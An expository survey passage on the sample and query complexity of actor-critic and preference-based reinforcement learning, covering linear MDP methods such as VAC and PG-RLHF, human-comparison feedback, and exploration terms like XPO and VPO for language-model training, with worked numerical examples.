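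Even in a perfect linear MDP, a log-linear actor may be unable to fit the critic closely. Suppose there is a single feature t between 0 and 1, and the critic estimates 20t, cut off at 10. If the actor uses the same feature, its best fit is about 13.3t, which is off by 3.3 at both t = ½ and t = 1. The error floor is then larger than the whole range of scores. A log-linear actor cannot fit the same cut-offs that made a sum of critics hard to describe, so the projection replaces the covering problem with an approximation problem.

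Lin and colleagues suggest using many more policy features than critic features, or a neural network. Raising d_x from 10 to 100 only doubles the off-policy count, but χ grows with √d_x, so the floor rises to 220b and the fit has to be about 2.6 times as close. A general-purpose grid with ten cells along each of the ten critic features would need 10¹⁰ policy features, which raises the count to 10¹⁶. The critics that arise in practice may be much easier to fit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives both rates without this condition on the fit, while the abstract of the full version requires the policy features to be "sufficiently expressive".

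The transfer error in PC-PG and COPOE compares the critic with the true values, which may not be linear. Here the environment is exactly linear, and the gap is between the actor and its own critic. The agent can therefore measure this gap at any state-action pair, but it can't measure the transfer error because it doesn't know the true values.

The condition is much stricter in another way, because b is a maximum, like the worst-case error ζ, rather than an average over the comparator's states.

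The proof doesn't seem to need the maximum. The actor's regret is an average over the states that the comparator visits, and the covering argument only requires ω to stay bounded. The same steps therefore give a floor of 2H times the misfit of the coreset fit, averaged over those states (taking the worst action in each). This floor would be a transfer error for the actor and, like the critic's, would be impossible to calculate in advance. A badly fitted state that the comparator never visits would not affect it unless the coreset contained that state.

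### Experiments with the parametric actor

Lin and colleagues first tested the off-policy algorithm on two small problems that are approximately linear MDPs, using the same features for actor and critic. The problems were a random environment with 15 states and 5 actions, and Deep Sea, a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent moves down one row per step, either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only large reward is in the bottom right corner. They compared three methods with the same noisy critic: the parametric actor, an actor that stores all past critics, and a value-based method without an actor. Each method ran for 600 episodes with 20 random seeds, and the reported curves are for the best settings found in a search.

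In the random environment, the actor with stored critics improved slightly faster at first. The parametric actor caught up within about 100 episodes and reached the same final return, while the value-based method levelled off much lower. In Deep Sea, all three performed about equally. The projection therefore did little harm in either environment, even though an actor that shares the critic's features can't reproduce the critic's cut-offs. This suggests that the worst-case floor is pessimistic.

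On a 15 × 15 version of Deep Sea, removing the noise lowered the algorithm's average returns at the smaller feature dimensions tested. The main experiments had a horizon of 100 and used a single estimate (M = 1) with noise levels σ up to 0.1. For that horizon, the theorem requires σ to be above 1,200, so the experiments support the general design but don't test the guarantee.

The second set of experiments used Atari video games, with neural networks for both actor and critic. Lin and colleagues changed the algorithm considerably. They replaced the coreset with a buffer of visited state-action pairs and plain gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, and again used only one critic estimate. They trained each method for 10 million time steps per game, with five runs. The on-policy version performed as well as PPO or better. The off-policy version matched or exceeded DQN, a standard value-based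 method, in most of the games. Lin and colleagues present these results as learning curves rather than a table of scores.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Lin and colleagues tuned its step size and two noise settings but ran PPO and DQN with recommended or default settings. They also didn't run the method on Atari without noise, so the results don't show whether exploration contributed to its performance.

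### Optimism from a single objective

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, use neither a bonus nor noise. Before each episode, their value-incentivised actor-critic method (VAC) chooses a critic f and a policy π together, as the pair that maximises

(value of π from s₁ according to f) − c · L(f, π)

The penalty L measures how badly f violates the Bellman equation for π on all the stored transitions. It is the squared regression error of f minus the smallest squared error that any linear critic could achieve with the same targets. The subtraction removes the error caused by random transitions. For example, if a move leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, the correct estimate of 5 has a mean squared error of 25. The best possible fit has the same error, so the penalty is 0.

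A one-step game shows where the optimism comes from. Suppose the agent has tried an action n times and received an average reward of r̄. The penalty for an estimate f is then n(f − r̄)². For a policy that always plays this action, the objective is f − cn(f − r̄)², which is largest at

f = r̄ + 1/(2cn), where it equals r̄ + 1/(4cn)

The estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose one action averages 6 after 99 tries and another averages 4 after 2 tries. Their estimates are 6.05 and 6.5, so the agent plays the second. If the second action's average stays at 4, its estimate falls to 5.67 after one more try, and the agent returns to the first.

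Yang and colleagues start from the problem of maximising the policy's value subject to the critic satisfying the Bellman equation everywhere. The solution is the optimal policy with its true values. They turn the constraint into a penalty using Lagrange multipliers with a quadratic regulariser, which gives the objective above. An agent can only measure the penalty on its data, so the critic can exceed the true values where data are scarce. An earlier method, MEX, has a similar objective but uses the Bellman equation for the optimal policy, which puts a maximum over actions inside the penalty. VAC avoids this inner optimisation by treating the policy as a separate variable.

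The regret proof compares the chosen pair with the optimal values Q* and a nearly optimal policy. That pair was also available, so the chosen one must score at least as high. Its estimated value can therefore fall short of the optimum by at most c times the penalty for Q*, which is of order dH³ even though Q* is correct, because the data are noisy. The other part of the regret is the amount by which the critic overestimates its own policy. Over K episodes, this is at most c/2 times the squared Bellman errors on past data, plus a term of order dH/c. The chosen pair has already paid a penalty for those errors, so they cancel, which leaves

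regret ≤ about c·dH³K + dH/c

With c = 1/(H√K), both terms are dH²√K, which corresponds to d²H⁴/ε² episodes. This is 10⁶ in the example and H times the lower bound. In the discounted setting, Yang and colleagues obtain a sample complexity of d²/((1−γ)⁵ε²), or 10⁷.

VAC also restricts its policies to log-linear ones, so each is described by only d numbers per step and the covering number stays small. It avoids the approximation problem of projected NPG because its proof only requires the class to contain a policy close to the optimal one. Since Q* is exactly linear, a softmax of a large multiple of Q* is close enough. The projected actor has to approximate every critic along the way, including its cut-offs.

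| Method | Episodes for error ε | Example, ε = 1 | Condition beyond a linear MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, noise, on-policy | d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ | 10¹² | policy features fit every critic |
| Lin and colleagues, noise, off-policy | (d⁴ + d²d_x)H⁴/ε² | 10⁸ | policy features fit every critic |
| Lin and colleagues, bonus, off-policy | (d³ + d·d_x)H⁴/ε² | 10⁷ | policy features fit every critic |
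| Yang and colleagues | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | exact maximisation of the joint objective |
| Cassel and Rosenberg | (d³H⁴ + dH⁵)/ε² | 10⁷ plus lower-order cost | none |

VAC has the same sample complexity as ELEANOR, the value-based algorithm that is not computationally efficient. The comparison is apt because the theorem for VAC assumes that the agent finds the best pair of critic and policy before every episode. Yang and colleagues call the objective easy to optimise and suggest alternating between fitting the critic with the policy held fixed and improving the policy by gradient steps. They don't prove that this finds the maximum.

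It can fail even in the one-step game. If the current policy plays an action with probability p, the best critic for that policy adds p/(2cn) to the action's average reward, so an action the policy rarely plays gets hardly any optimism. Let p now be the probability of the second action. With the numbers above, that action's estimate is 4 + 5p and the first's is about 6 + 0.1(1 − p), so the second is higher only if p is above 0.41. A policy that starts with p = 0.1 therefore shifts further towards the first action, even though always playing the second would score higher on the full objective. An elliptical bonus avoids this problem because it depends only on the data, not on the current policy. Experiments would be needed to show whether the problem matters for neural networks, and Yang and colleagues leave them to future work.

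## What does it cost to learn the reward from human comparisons?

In all the counts so far, the agent observes a reward after every move. If its only feedback is a person's choice between two trajectories, the trajectories the agent plays and the queries people answer need separate counts. Queries are usually scarcer. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback in its training.

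*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) analyses an optimistic actor-critic method that learns from human comparisons. The algorithm, PG-RLHF, adds a reward-learning step to the policy-cover method PC-PG.

### How PG-RLHF works

The algorithm runs in J phases. At the start of each phase, the agent plays its latest policy and adds it to the cover, as in PC-PG. It then collects M comparisons of two trajectories each. For the first trajectory, the agent picks a past policy at random and runs it from a state-action pair in the cover the agent had when it trained that policy. The second comes from a fixed baseline policy that starts in s₁. Both trajectories end with probability 1−γ after each step, and a person says which one is better.

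Next, the agent fits a linear reward r̂(s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ̂ to the answers by logistic regression, with ‖μ̂‖ ≤ 1. The input for each pair is the difference x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along trajectory τ.

The agent then makes K natural policy gradient updates using r̂ plus PC-PG's bonus, and requests no more human comparisons until the next phase. It fits each critic to N Monte Carlo returns computed from r̂. The bonus only rewards reaching unexplored states and doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. That uncertainty shrinks because the compared trajectories start from the cover, so people see more of the game as the cover grows.

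Each fit uses only the M comparisons from the current phase. A comparison between two trajectories stays valid when the policy changes, so an agent that kept its old comparisons could probably use fewer queries.

### Five sources of error

With probability at least 1−δ, the shortfall of the returned policy is at most the sum of five terms. Without constants and logarithms, they are:

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
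|---|---|---|
| Misfit of the critic | √(A·ε_bias)/(1−γ) | better features |
| Slow actor | 1/((1−γ)³√K) | more updates |
| Critic's sampling error | √(cJ)/((1−γ)³N^(1/4)) | more returns per update |
| Error in the learned reward | √(cJdF)/((1−γ)²(qM)^(1/4)) | more comparisons |
| Unexplored pairs | d/((1−γ)cJ) | more phases |

Here c is the threshold below which a state-action pair counts as known. The constant q describes the baseline policy, and F depends on how large the differences in total reward can be.

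The first term is the floor caused by transfer error, the same as in PC-PG's detailed theorem. Learning from comparisons does not raise this floor, but only because the theorem assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the features. For two-layer neural networks of width m, Du and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra error that shrinks as m^(−1/16), so halving that error takes 65,536 times as many neurons.

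Because of the fourth root in the reward term, halving the term takes 16 times as many comparisons. The fourth root appears to be an artefact of the proof. An error in the reward changes the critic's targets, and the proof bounds the *squared* change in the fitted critic by a multiple of the change in the targets. But two least-squares fits over a convex set of functions are never further apart than their targets. Using this fact would replace M^(1/4) with √M, and halving the term would then take 4 times as many comparisons.

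### Why the proof adds up whole trajectories

A comparison depends only on the total rewards of the two sequences of moves, so it may never reveal the reward of a single move. Suppose that move A is always followed by move B, and that their rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. Comparisons can only reveal that the two are worth 1 together. Estimates of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B would fit every answer equally well and still predict every total correctly.

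The usual elliptical potential argument, which adds up the uncertainty of individual state-action pairs, fails here. Suppose the agent has made 100 comparisons in which one trajectory contained A and B and the other contained neither. With one-hot features and λ = 1, the matrix of past comparisons is

Λ = 100 · (1,1)(1,1)ᵀ + I

The uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is 0.71 for A alone and for B alone, and more comparisons of this kind never bring either below 0.70. For the trajectory's summed features (1,1), the uncertainty is only 0.10 and keeps falling as comparisons are added.

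Du and colleagues therefore add up the features first and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality afterwards:

|φ(τ)·(μ̂ − μ*)| ≤ √(φ(τ)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(τ)) · √((μ̂ − μ*)ᵀΣ(μ̂ − μ*))

where μ* is the true reward vector and Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity. The second factor is the error of the logistic regression, which is of order F√(d/M) apart from a contribution from that small multiple. The first is an elliptical bonus for a whole trajectory.

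One mismatch remains. The elliptical potential lemma needs the same kind of vector in the bonus and in the matrix, but the bonus contains φ(τ) and the matrix contains differences x. The proof writes φ(τ) as x + φ(τ′) and treats the two parts separately. The squared bonuses of the differences add up to order d log J over the phases, by the lemma. The part from the baseline requires an assumption, which is that for every direction v, every policy and every starting pair,

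average of (v·x)² ≥ q · average of (v·φ(τ′))²

for some fixed q between 0 and 1. The baseline's squared bonuses then add up to about (d/q) log J.

Because the two trajectories are independent, the left-hand side is at least the variance of v·φ(τ′). The condition therefore holds if the baseline's own trajectories vary enough in every direction, which favours a fairly random baseline. But even a random baseline can fail if the features are one-hot and the starting position never recurs. Every trajectory then contains exactly one first move, so the first-move features sum to 1 in both trajectories and to 0 in x. In the direction that sums these features, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is q.

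Du and colleagues' test environment has this structure, so their theorem does not strictly apply to it. This is probably harmless, because adding the same amount to the reward of every first move doesn't change which move is best, and many of the compared trajectories start elsewhere.

### Are queries a small share of the samples?

The test environment, called Bidirectional Lock, has a starting position, two locks of five steps each and five possible moves. The correct first move leads to the first lock. Inside a lock, the correct move keeps the agent on track 95% of the time, and any other move puts it on a losing track permanently. Finishing the first lock gives a reward of 1, and finishing the second gives 0.3. Each step on a losing track earns 0.02, which a short-sighted agent may settle for. Random play would finish the first lock about once in 3,800 games, even if no game ended early.

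The algorithm ran for 30 phases. In each phase it used 2,500 trajectories to measure the cover, 2,500 comparisons with two trajectories each, and K updates with 2,500 returns each. A return also takes two trajectories, one to reach a starting pair and one to measure its value. The total is

30 × (2,500 + 2 × 2,500 + 2 × 2,500 × K)

| Updates per phase, K | Trajectories | Queries | Queries per trajectory |
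|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 million | 75,000 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 15.2 million | 75,000 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 30.2 million | 75,000 | 0.25% |

Across 50 runs, PG-RLHF learned policies comparable to those of PC-PG, which observed the true rewards. The comparisons required 150,000 extra trajectories, at most 2% of the total. But PG-RLHF used 75,000 queries, 2.5 times as many as InstructGPT, on a problem with only 110 state-action pairs.

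Du and colleagues give a general explanation of why so little feedback is enough. The agent asks M questions per phase but collects N returns for each of K updates. The critic's sampling error shrinks as N^(−1/4) and the reward error as M^(−1/4), so they take M and N to be about equal. The share of queries is therefore about 1/K.

This argument leaves out F. At a difference of x in total reward, the slope of the logistic function is 1/F, where

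F = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ

A small slope means that the answers hardly change when the reward does. In the theorem x is the largest difference that the bounds on trajectory length and reward weights allow, and M has to grow with F²:

| Exponent x | Chance that the person picks the better trajectory | F | F² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million |

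In the lock, no trajectory earns more than 1 point, so differences in total reward stay below the value in the second row. If the exponent were 10 instead of 1, as it could be in the ten-move game, the same bound would require 19 million times as many comparisons. That would raise the 75,000 queries to 1.4 trillion, about 47,000 for every trajectory in the largest experiment. The experiment is consistent with a share of 1/K when rewards are small, but it does not test the claim for a wide range of rewards.

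A more basic problem with the theorem is that F grows with the number of comparisons. Trajectories have random lengths, so the longest one is likely to be longer when the agent samples more of them. The proof bounds this length by log(1/δ′)/(1−γ) and sets the exponent in F to twice that bound. It also makes δ′ smaller than 1/M so that the bound holds for every trajectory. For γ = 0.9, √F is then at least M¹⁰, which far outweighs the M^(1/4) in the denominator. As stated, the theorem's bound gets worse with every additional comparison, and no number of comparisons satisfies the proof's requirement.

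Showing people only the first part of a long trajectory should solve this problem. Cutting every trajectory off after 50 steps makes the exponent a fixed number and changes a policy's value by at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05 points. But the exponent could still be 50 or more, so the dependence on the reward range would remain exponential.

The total number of samples is also large. Du and colleagues' final formula is of order 1/ε¹⁸, so halving ε multiplies it by 262,144. Most of the total comes from measuring the cover very precisely in every phase. The last line of the calculation drops the comparison term that contains F². A table in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists sample counts between 1/ε² and 1/ε⁴ for optimistic policy optimisation with linear features and observed rewards. Queries can be a small share of the total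 simply because the method needs so many trajectories.

### Comparing with a stronger opponent

The exponential arises partly because people compare each trajectory with a baseline. Suppose one trajectory is worth 10 points, another 9, and the baseline 0. People prefer the first to the baseline in all but 1 of 22,000 comparisons, and the second in all but 1 of 8,100. Telling the two apart this way takes about 100,000 comparisons of each with the baseline. If people compare the two directly, they pick the better one 73% of the time, so a few dozen queries are enough.

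*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into an algorithm, SE-POPO, for one-step problems, where the agent sees a prompt and gives one response. SE-POPO runs for about R intervals, where R is the range of possible rewards. In each interval, it compares the learner's responses with those of a fixed opponent. At the end of the interval, the learner's policy becomes the next opponent.

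Within an interval, the learner is optimistic about win rates instead of rewards. It looks for a reward function that explains the past answers well and whose best policy has a high predicted win rate against the opponent. The learner's actual win rate then approaches the best policy's. The total shortfall over T rounds is of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors, with no exponential factor.

A good win rate against a weak opponent says little about reward. If the opponent scores 0, a response worth 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one worth 10 wins 99.995%. But as long as the best response is far ahead, a learner that nearly matches its win rate must win well over half its comparisons, so it must be better than the opponent by some constant amount. About R such improvements bring the opponent close to the best policy. From then on, win rates do measure rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that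 if a response y is at most 1 point better than the opponent's response y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [Pr(y* preferred to y′) − Pr(y preferred to y′)]

where y* is the best response. The resulting number of samples is of order

d R⁷ log|ℛ| / ε²

where ℛ is the set of candidate reward functions. This was the first bound under the Bradley-Terry model that is polynomial in R, and it answered an open question. For moderate ranges, however, a seventh power is no smaller than an exponential. If we ignore constants, R⁷ is below e^(2R) from a range of 7 and below e^R only from a range of 22. In the running example R⁷ is 10⁷ and e^R is 22,000.

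The bound also assumes that the preference *probabilities* are linear in d known features. A logistic function of a linear reward is not linear in the same features, so this d may need to be much larger than the 10 in the running example.

An experiment with a language model supports the choice of opponent. Chen and colleagues trained one model on pairs of responses from its latest version, and another on pairs in which one response came from the original model. After three rounds, the two models beat the original in 91% and 89% of comparisons, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts its text and main results.) Once the second model could reliably beat the weaker original, it had little more to learn from comparisons with it.

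PG-RLHF always compares with the same baseline. Du and colleagues chose a fixed baseline because it makes the matrix of differences easier to control, but it also tends to produce the lopsided comparisons that carry little information. Chen and colleagues left open the extension to problems with many steps.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

The agent can also save queries by skipping those whose answers it can already predict. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, built an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people who answer the queries. It keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether all the functions in the set give nearly the same difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory.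 If they do, it returns that difference. If not, it asks people to compare the two trajectories many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and removes the functions that are inconsistent with it.

The learning algorithm only has to tolerate small errors in its rewards. If it still works with errors up to g, it needs exactly as many samples as before, and the number of queries is of order

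d²F²/g²

for a linear reward. About d trajectories are surprising enough to need a query, and each needs about dF²/g² repetitions. The number of queries does not grow with the number of samples.

Most linear actor-critic methods need a reward for every move, so people would have to compare single moves instead of whole games. The rewards of two moves differ by at most 1, which keeps F at 5.1. Wang and colleagues combine the interface with the value-based algorithm GOLF, which takes about 2.6 million queries in the running example, again ignoring constants and logarithms. But comparing single moves helps only if people can judge a move's immediate reward in isolation. If they compare whole games, F² rises to 490 million, and the reference trajectory is a weak baseline because it comes from a random policy.

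Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from rewards. This is true of the number of samples, and of the number of queries if the slope of the logistic function is treated as a constant. But they note that the slope shrinks exponentially with the horizon.

Wu and Sun's method, PR-LSVI, works directly with comparisons of whole trajectories in a linear MDP. It is value-based, with no separate actor, and explores through random noise instead of bonuses. As the example with moves A and B shows, uncertainty about a total is not the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. A bonus for a whole trajectory therefore cannot be split into bonuses for single steps, so the agent could not plan backwards step by step. PR-LSVI adds one random vector to μ̂, drawn so that its spread matches the uncertainty about whole trajectories. This still gives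 an ordinary reward for each move, so the agent can plan step by step. Wu and Sun describe their algorithm as the first that is computationally efficient and has sublinear worst-case regret from preferences, even for problems small enough to fit in a table.

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) also estimates the reward from differences between whole trajectories and, separately, the next state's value from observed transitions. It studies problems where a kernel replaces the finite list of features.

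In each round, PR-LSVI plays one trajectory with its latest policy and one with the policy from the round before. It then considers random pairs of reward vectors from its current distribution and calculates how much they disagree, on average, about the difference between the two trajectories. It asks a person only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold u. Over T rounds, up to logarithms,

regret ≤ u√d·T + d³H^(5/2)G√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)G³

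queries ≤ d⁴G⁴/u²

where G² is F plus the squared bound on the length of the reward vector.

Setting the threshold to u = T^(−β), with β at most ½, gives a regret of order T^(1−β) and T^(2β) queries, considering only the dependence on T. With T = 10⁸, for example, β = ¼ gives a regret of 10⁶ with 10⁴ queries, while β = ½ gives a regret of 10⁴ with a query in every round. A lower bound from one-step problems shows that no algorithm can improve on these exponents. The average regret per round is T^(−β), so reaching an average regret of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, however many rounds the agent plays.

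The other factors are large. In the running example, G² is about 23,000, because F alone is 22,000. Even for ε = 1, the last term of the regret bound requires more than 10²⁰ rounds. Comparing two recent policies should usually keep the differences in reward small, but the proof still allows for the largest possible difference.

| Method | What people compare | Queries for error ε | Example, ε = 1 |
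|---|---|---|---|
| PG-RLHF | whole games, with a fixed baseline | d⁷F²/((1−γ)²²ε¹²q²) | 5 × 10³⁷ |
| Wang and colleagues, with GOLF | single moves | d³H²F²/ε² | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Wu and Sun | whole games from two recent policies | d⁵G⁴/ε² | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Chen and colleagues | single responses, with an improving opponent | dR⁷ log\|ℛ\|/ε² | 10⁹ if log\|ℛ\| is about d |

The PG-RLHF entry assumes a fixed exponent of 10 and a q close to 1. Chen and colleagues' bound covers only one-step problems, so the last row is not a solution to the ten-move game.

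### When people do not follow the Bradley-Terry model

All these methods infer the sizes of reward differences from how often people give each answer. If people always picked the better trajectory, their answers would reveal only the ranking of the trajectories. Suppose a safe move always leads to a middling result, and a risky move leads to a good or a bad result with equal probability. If the bad, middling and good results are worth 0, 4 and 10, the risky move is better, but if they are worth 0, 6 and 10, the safe move is better. People would give the same answers in both cases, because the ranking of the results is the same. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when people always pick the better trajectory. The same is true when the function that connects reward differences to answers is unknown, even if there are only two candidates.

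A related problem is that the interface by Wang and colleagues treats repeated answers to the same query as independent. In the example, it may need about 260,000 answers about the same pair of moves. One person would probably give the same answer every time. Different people's answers would vary, but partly because their tastes differ, which the model treats as noise around one shared reward. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own result that ranking K items at once can reduce the number of queries by a factor of about K. They doubt that anyone would rank several copies of the same two items independently.

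People may also judge a trajectory by its ending or its worst moment instead of its total reward. Maximum likelihood then selects the linear reward that best fits their answers, and more comparisons do not remove the remaining error. PG-RLHF's theorem has no term for this error, because ε_bias measures only how well the critic fits the values under the true reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies learners that combine several imperfect sources of feedback, with linear preference models as a special case.

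Preferences can even be circular. Suppose people prefer policy X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each with probability ⅔. No reward function can represent this, and with equal numbers of comparisons the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Wang and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that people prefer to any other at least half the time. In this example, it picks X, Y or Z with equal probability.

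If preferences depend only on how a game ends, the agent can find this policy by playing against itself. In each episode, two copies of a learning algorithm each play a game, and a person compares the two final positions. The copy whose position is preferred receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each copy's rewards change as the other learns, so the algorithm must handle adversarial rewards while observing only the rewards on its own path. Some recent policy optimisation methods for adversarial linear MDPs can do this. If such an algorithm has a regret of at most C√K over K episodes with high probability, (4C/ε)² episodes are enough to come within ε of a von Neumann winner. But this approach needs a human answer after every episode, so it saves no queries.

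## When a language model is trained from feedback, is optimism needed or is the base model's coverage enough?

The best-known use of learning from human comparisons is training language models. This training starts from a base model that already writes fluent and often correct responses, rather than from a uniform policy. If the base model produces good responses reasonably often, ordinary sampling will find them and optimism may be unnecessary.

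### One prompt, one response

Most of the theory on this question treats the problem as a single step. The model receives a prompt x and writes a complete response y, which then gets a reward r(x,y) or a comparison with another response. The usual objective is

J(π) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where J is the average reward and the penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the base model. This has the same form as an NPG step, with the base model in place of the previous policy, so a large η now means a weak penalty. The policy that maximises the objective is

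π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1, so the running example's target of ε = 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 becomes ε = 0.1.

Much of the linear theory carries over to language models. If the reward is linear in known features, the best policy is softmax-linear, so its probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times the exponential of a linear function. The mirror-descent analysis applies to each prompt, and the elliptical potential lemma still limits how often a feature direction can be new.

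With only one step, there is no later value to estimate, so there are no Bellman backups and a reward model replaces the critic. Without cut-offs, the sum of past critics is also not a problem.

### An exploration term in the preference loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

r(x,y) = (1/η) log[π*(y|x)/π_base(y|x)] + V*(x), where V*(x) = (1/η) log Z(x)

In the same way, any policy implies a reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore needs no separate reward model. It searches for the policy whose implied rewards make the observed comparisons most probable. Online DPO repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, collects a judgement of which is better, and refits the policy.

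Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this passive sampling can fail even with only two possible responses. For any η above about 11.5, there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½·exp(η/8) rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. For η = 100, that is about 134,000 rounds.

For example, suppose the two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the base model picks the better one with probability e^(−η/8), or about 4 in a million for η = 100. Always giving the better response incurs a penalty of (1/η)·log(e^(η/8)) = 1/8, far less than the reward gained, which is nearly 1. But it takes about 270,000 samples on average for the base model to produce the better response once.

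Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the loss that DPO minimises:

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ)

where the ỹᵢ are responses that the base model wrote in earlier rounds. This looks odd as a form of optimism, because it lowers the probability of what the base model usually writes. The explanation comes from solving the identity above for V:

V(x) = r(x,y) − (1/η) log[π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)]

V is the best penalised value achievable if the rewards implied by π were correct. If we average both sides over the base model's responses, neither the base model's average reward nor π_base depends on π, so a lower average of log π means a higher V. Among policies that explain the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one that implies the highest achievable value. The value-incentivised actor-critic applies the same idea to its critic.

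For example, suppose the base model gives one response 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. The average of log π over the base model's responses is −0.06 for the base model and −0.69 for a policy that gives each response half the time. The extra term favours the second policy until comparisons show that the rare response is worse.

After T rounds, the best of XPO's policies has a penalised shortfall of order

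(V_max + 1) · e² · √(C_cov log|Π| / T)

up to logarithms. Here Π is the set of candidate policies, which must include the optimal one, and V_max limits the size of their implied rewards. The e² is the usual exponential dependence on the reward range, which is 1 here. C_cov is coverability, measured here for whole responses. With two responses it is at most 2, however rarely the base model gives the better one.

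XPO's bound does not grow exponentially with η. With 100 candidate policies, V_max = 1 and a target of 1/8, it is about 130,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for passive sampling is about the same at η = 100, but rises to 36 billion at η = 200. XPO can therefore use a very weak penalty, which also gives a guarantee for the reward without the penalty.

The proof splits the shortfall much as the earlier regret decomposition does. The extra term keeps the policy's implied value from falling far below the true optimum, and coverability limits the error of the implied rewards on the policy's own responses.

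XPO's extra term makes its objective non-convex, even for softmax-linear policies, so gradient steps may not find the minimum. XPO also has to draw the second response in each pair from the base model or another suitable source. According to Xie and colleagues, an agent that draws both responses from its current policy may fail to explore when the penalty is weak, even if the base model has good coverage. In a preliminary experiment with language models, XPO matched DPO variants that lack the extra term, with significantly less preference data.

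Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same term by a different route. Their method, VPO, fits a reward function by minimising

(loss on the comparisons) − α · (best penalised value under this reward)

Adding a constant to the reward would raise the second part without changing any comparison between responses. They rule this out by requiring the average reward to be 0 under a fixed calibration policy. Substituting the DPO identity then turns the second part into an average of log π over the calibration policy's responses. When the dataset is fixed, they reverse the sign of the second part, which makes the method pessimistic.

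For linear rewards with weight vectors of length at most W, the regret of VPO over T rounds is of order

exp(2W + ηW) · √(κdT)

where κ is the largest ratio between the calibration policy's probabilities and the base model's. The √T matches the rate for observed rewards. But exp(ηW) is largest when the penalty is weak, which is where passive sampling fails. With W = 1 and η = 100 it is about 10⁴³. This factor may not be just a weakness of the proof, because VPO draws both responses from its current policy.

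Cen and colleagues tested VPO on a problem with ten options. For the first 100 rounds, its cumulative regret was slightly higher than that of a method without the optimism term, but it was lower in the long run. The experiment used η = 1, so it does not test the weak-penalty case.

### How training can lose a good base model's coverage

The case against optimism starts from a base model that does not need much help. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by response coverage:

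C_base = the average over prompts of 1/π_base(optimal responses | x)

For each prompt, this is the expected number of attempts the base model needs to write an optimal response. If the model succeeds one time in six on every prompt, C_base is 6. Hard prompts dominate the average. If the success rate is ½ on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C_base is about 10,000.

The natural benchmark is Best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. For each prompt, it draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. The probability that none of them is optimal is at most C_base/N, so about C_base/ε responses per prompt keep this probability to at most ε. With C_base = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is 60 responses.

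Training can do far worse, even though it starts from the same model. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, which is plain gradient ascent on the average reward. For every ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with a single prompt and C_base of at most 6 on which REINFORCE needs exp(c/√ε) steps, for some constant c, at any learning rate up to 1/5. The gradients are exact and each response has its own parameter, so neither sampling noise nor shared features cause the failure. Adding a KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the failure, whatever the penalty's strength.

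A small example shows how the damage begins. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, a good response has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and 200 bad responses with reward 0 share the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.74. REINFORCE changes each response's parameter in proportion to

(its probability) × (its reward − the average reward)

This is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the good one. The good response is already common, so its parameter grows faster. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward rises from 0.740 to 0.742, but the probability of the best response falls from 0.2 to 0.1994.

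In this example the loss is tiny. In the construction by Huang and colleagues, it continues until the optimal response is exponentially rare, even as the average reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse. Progress then almost stops, because the gradient for a response is proportional to its probability.

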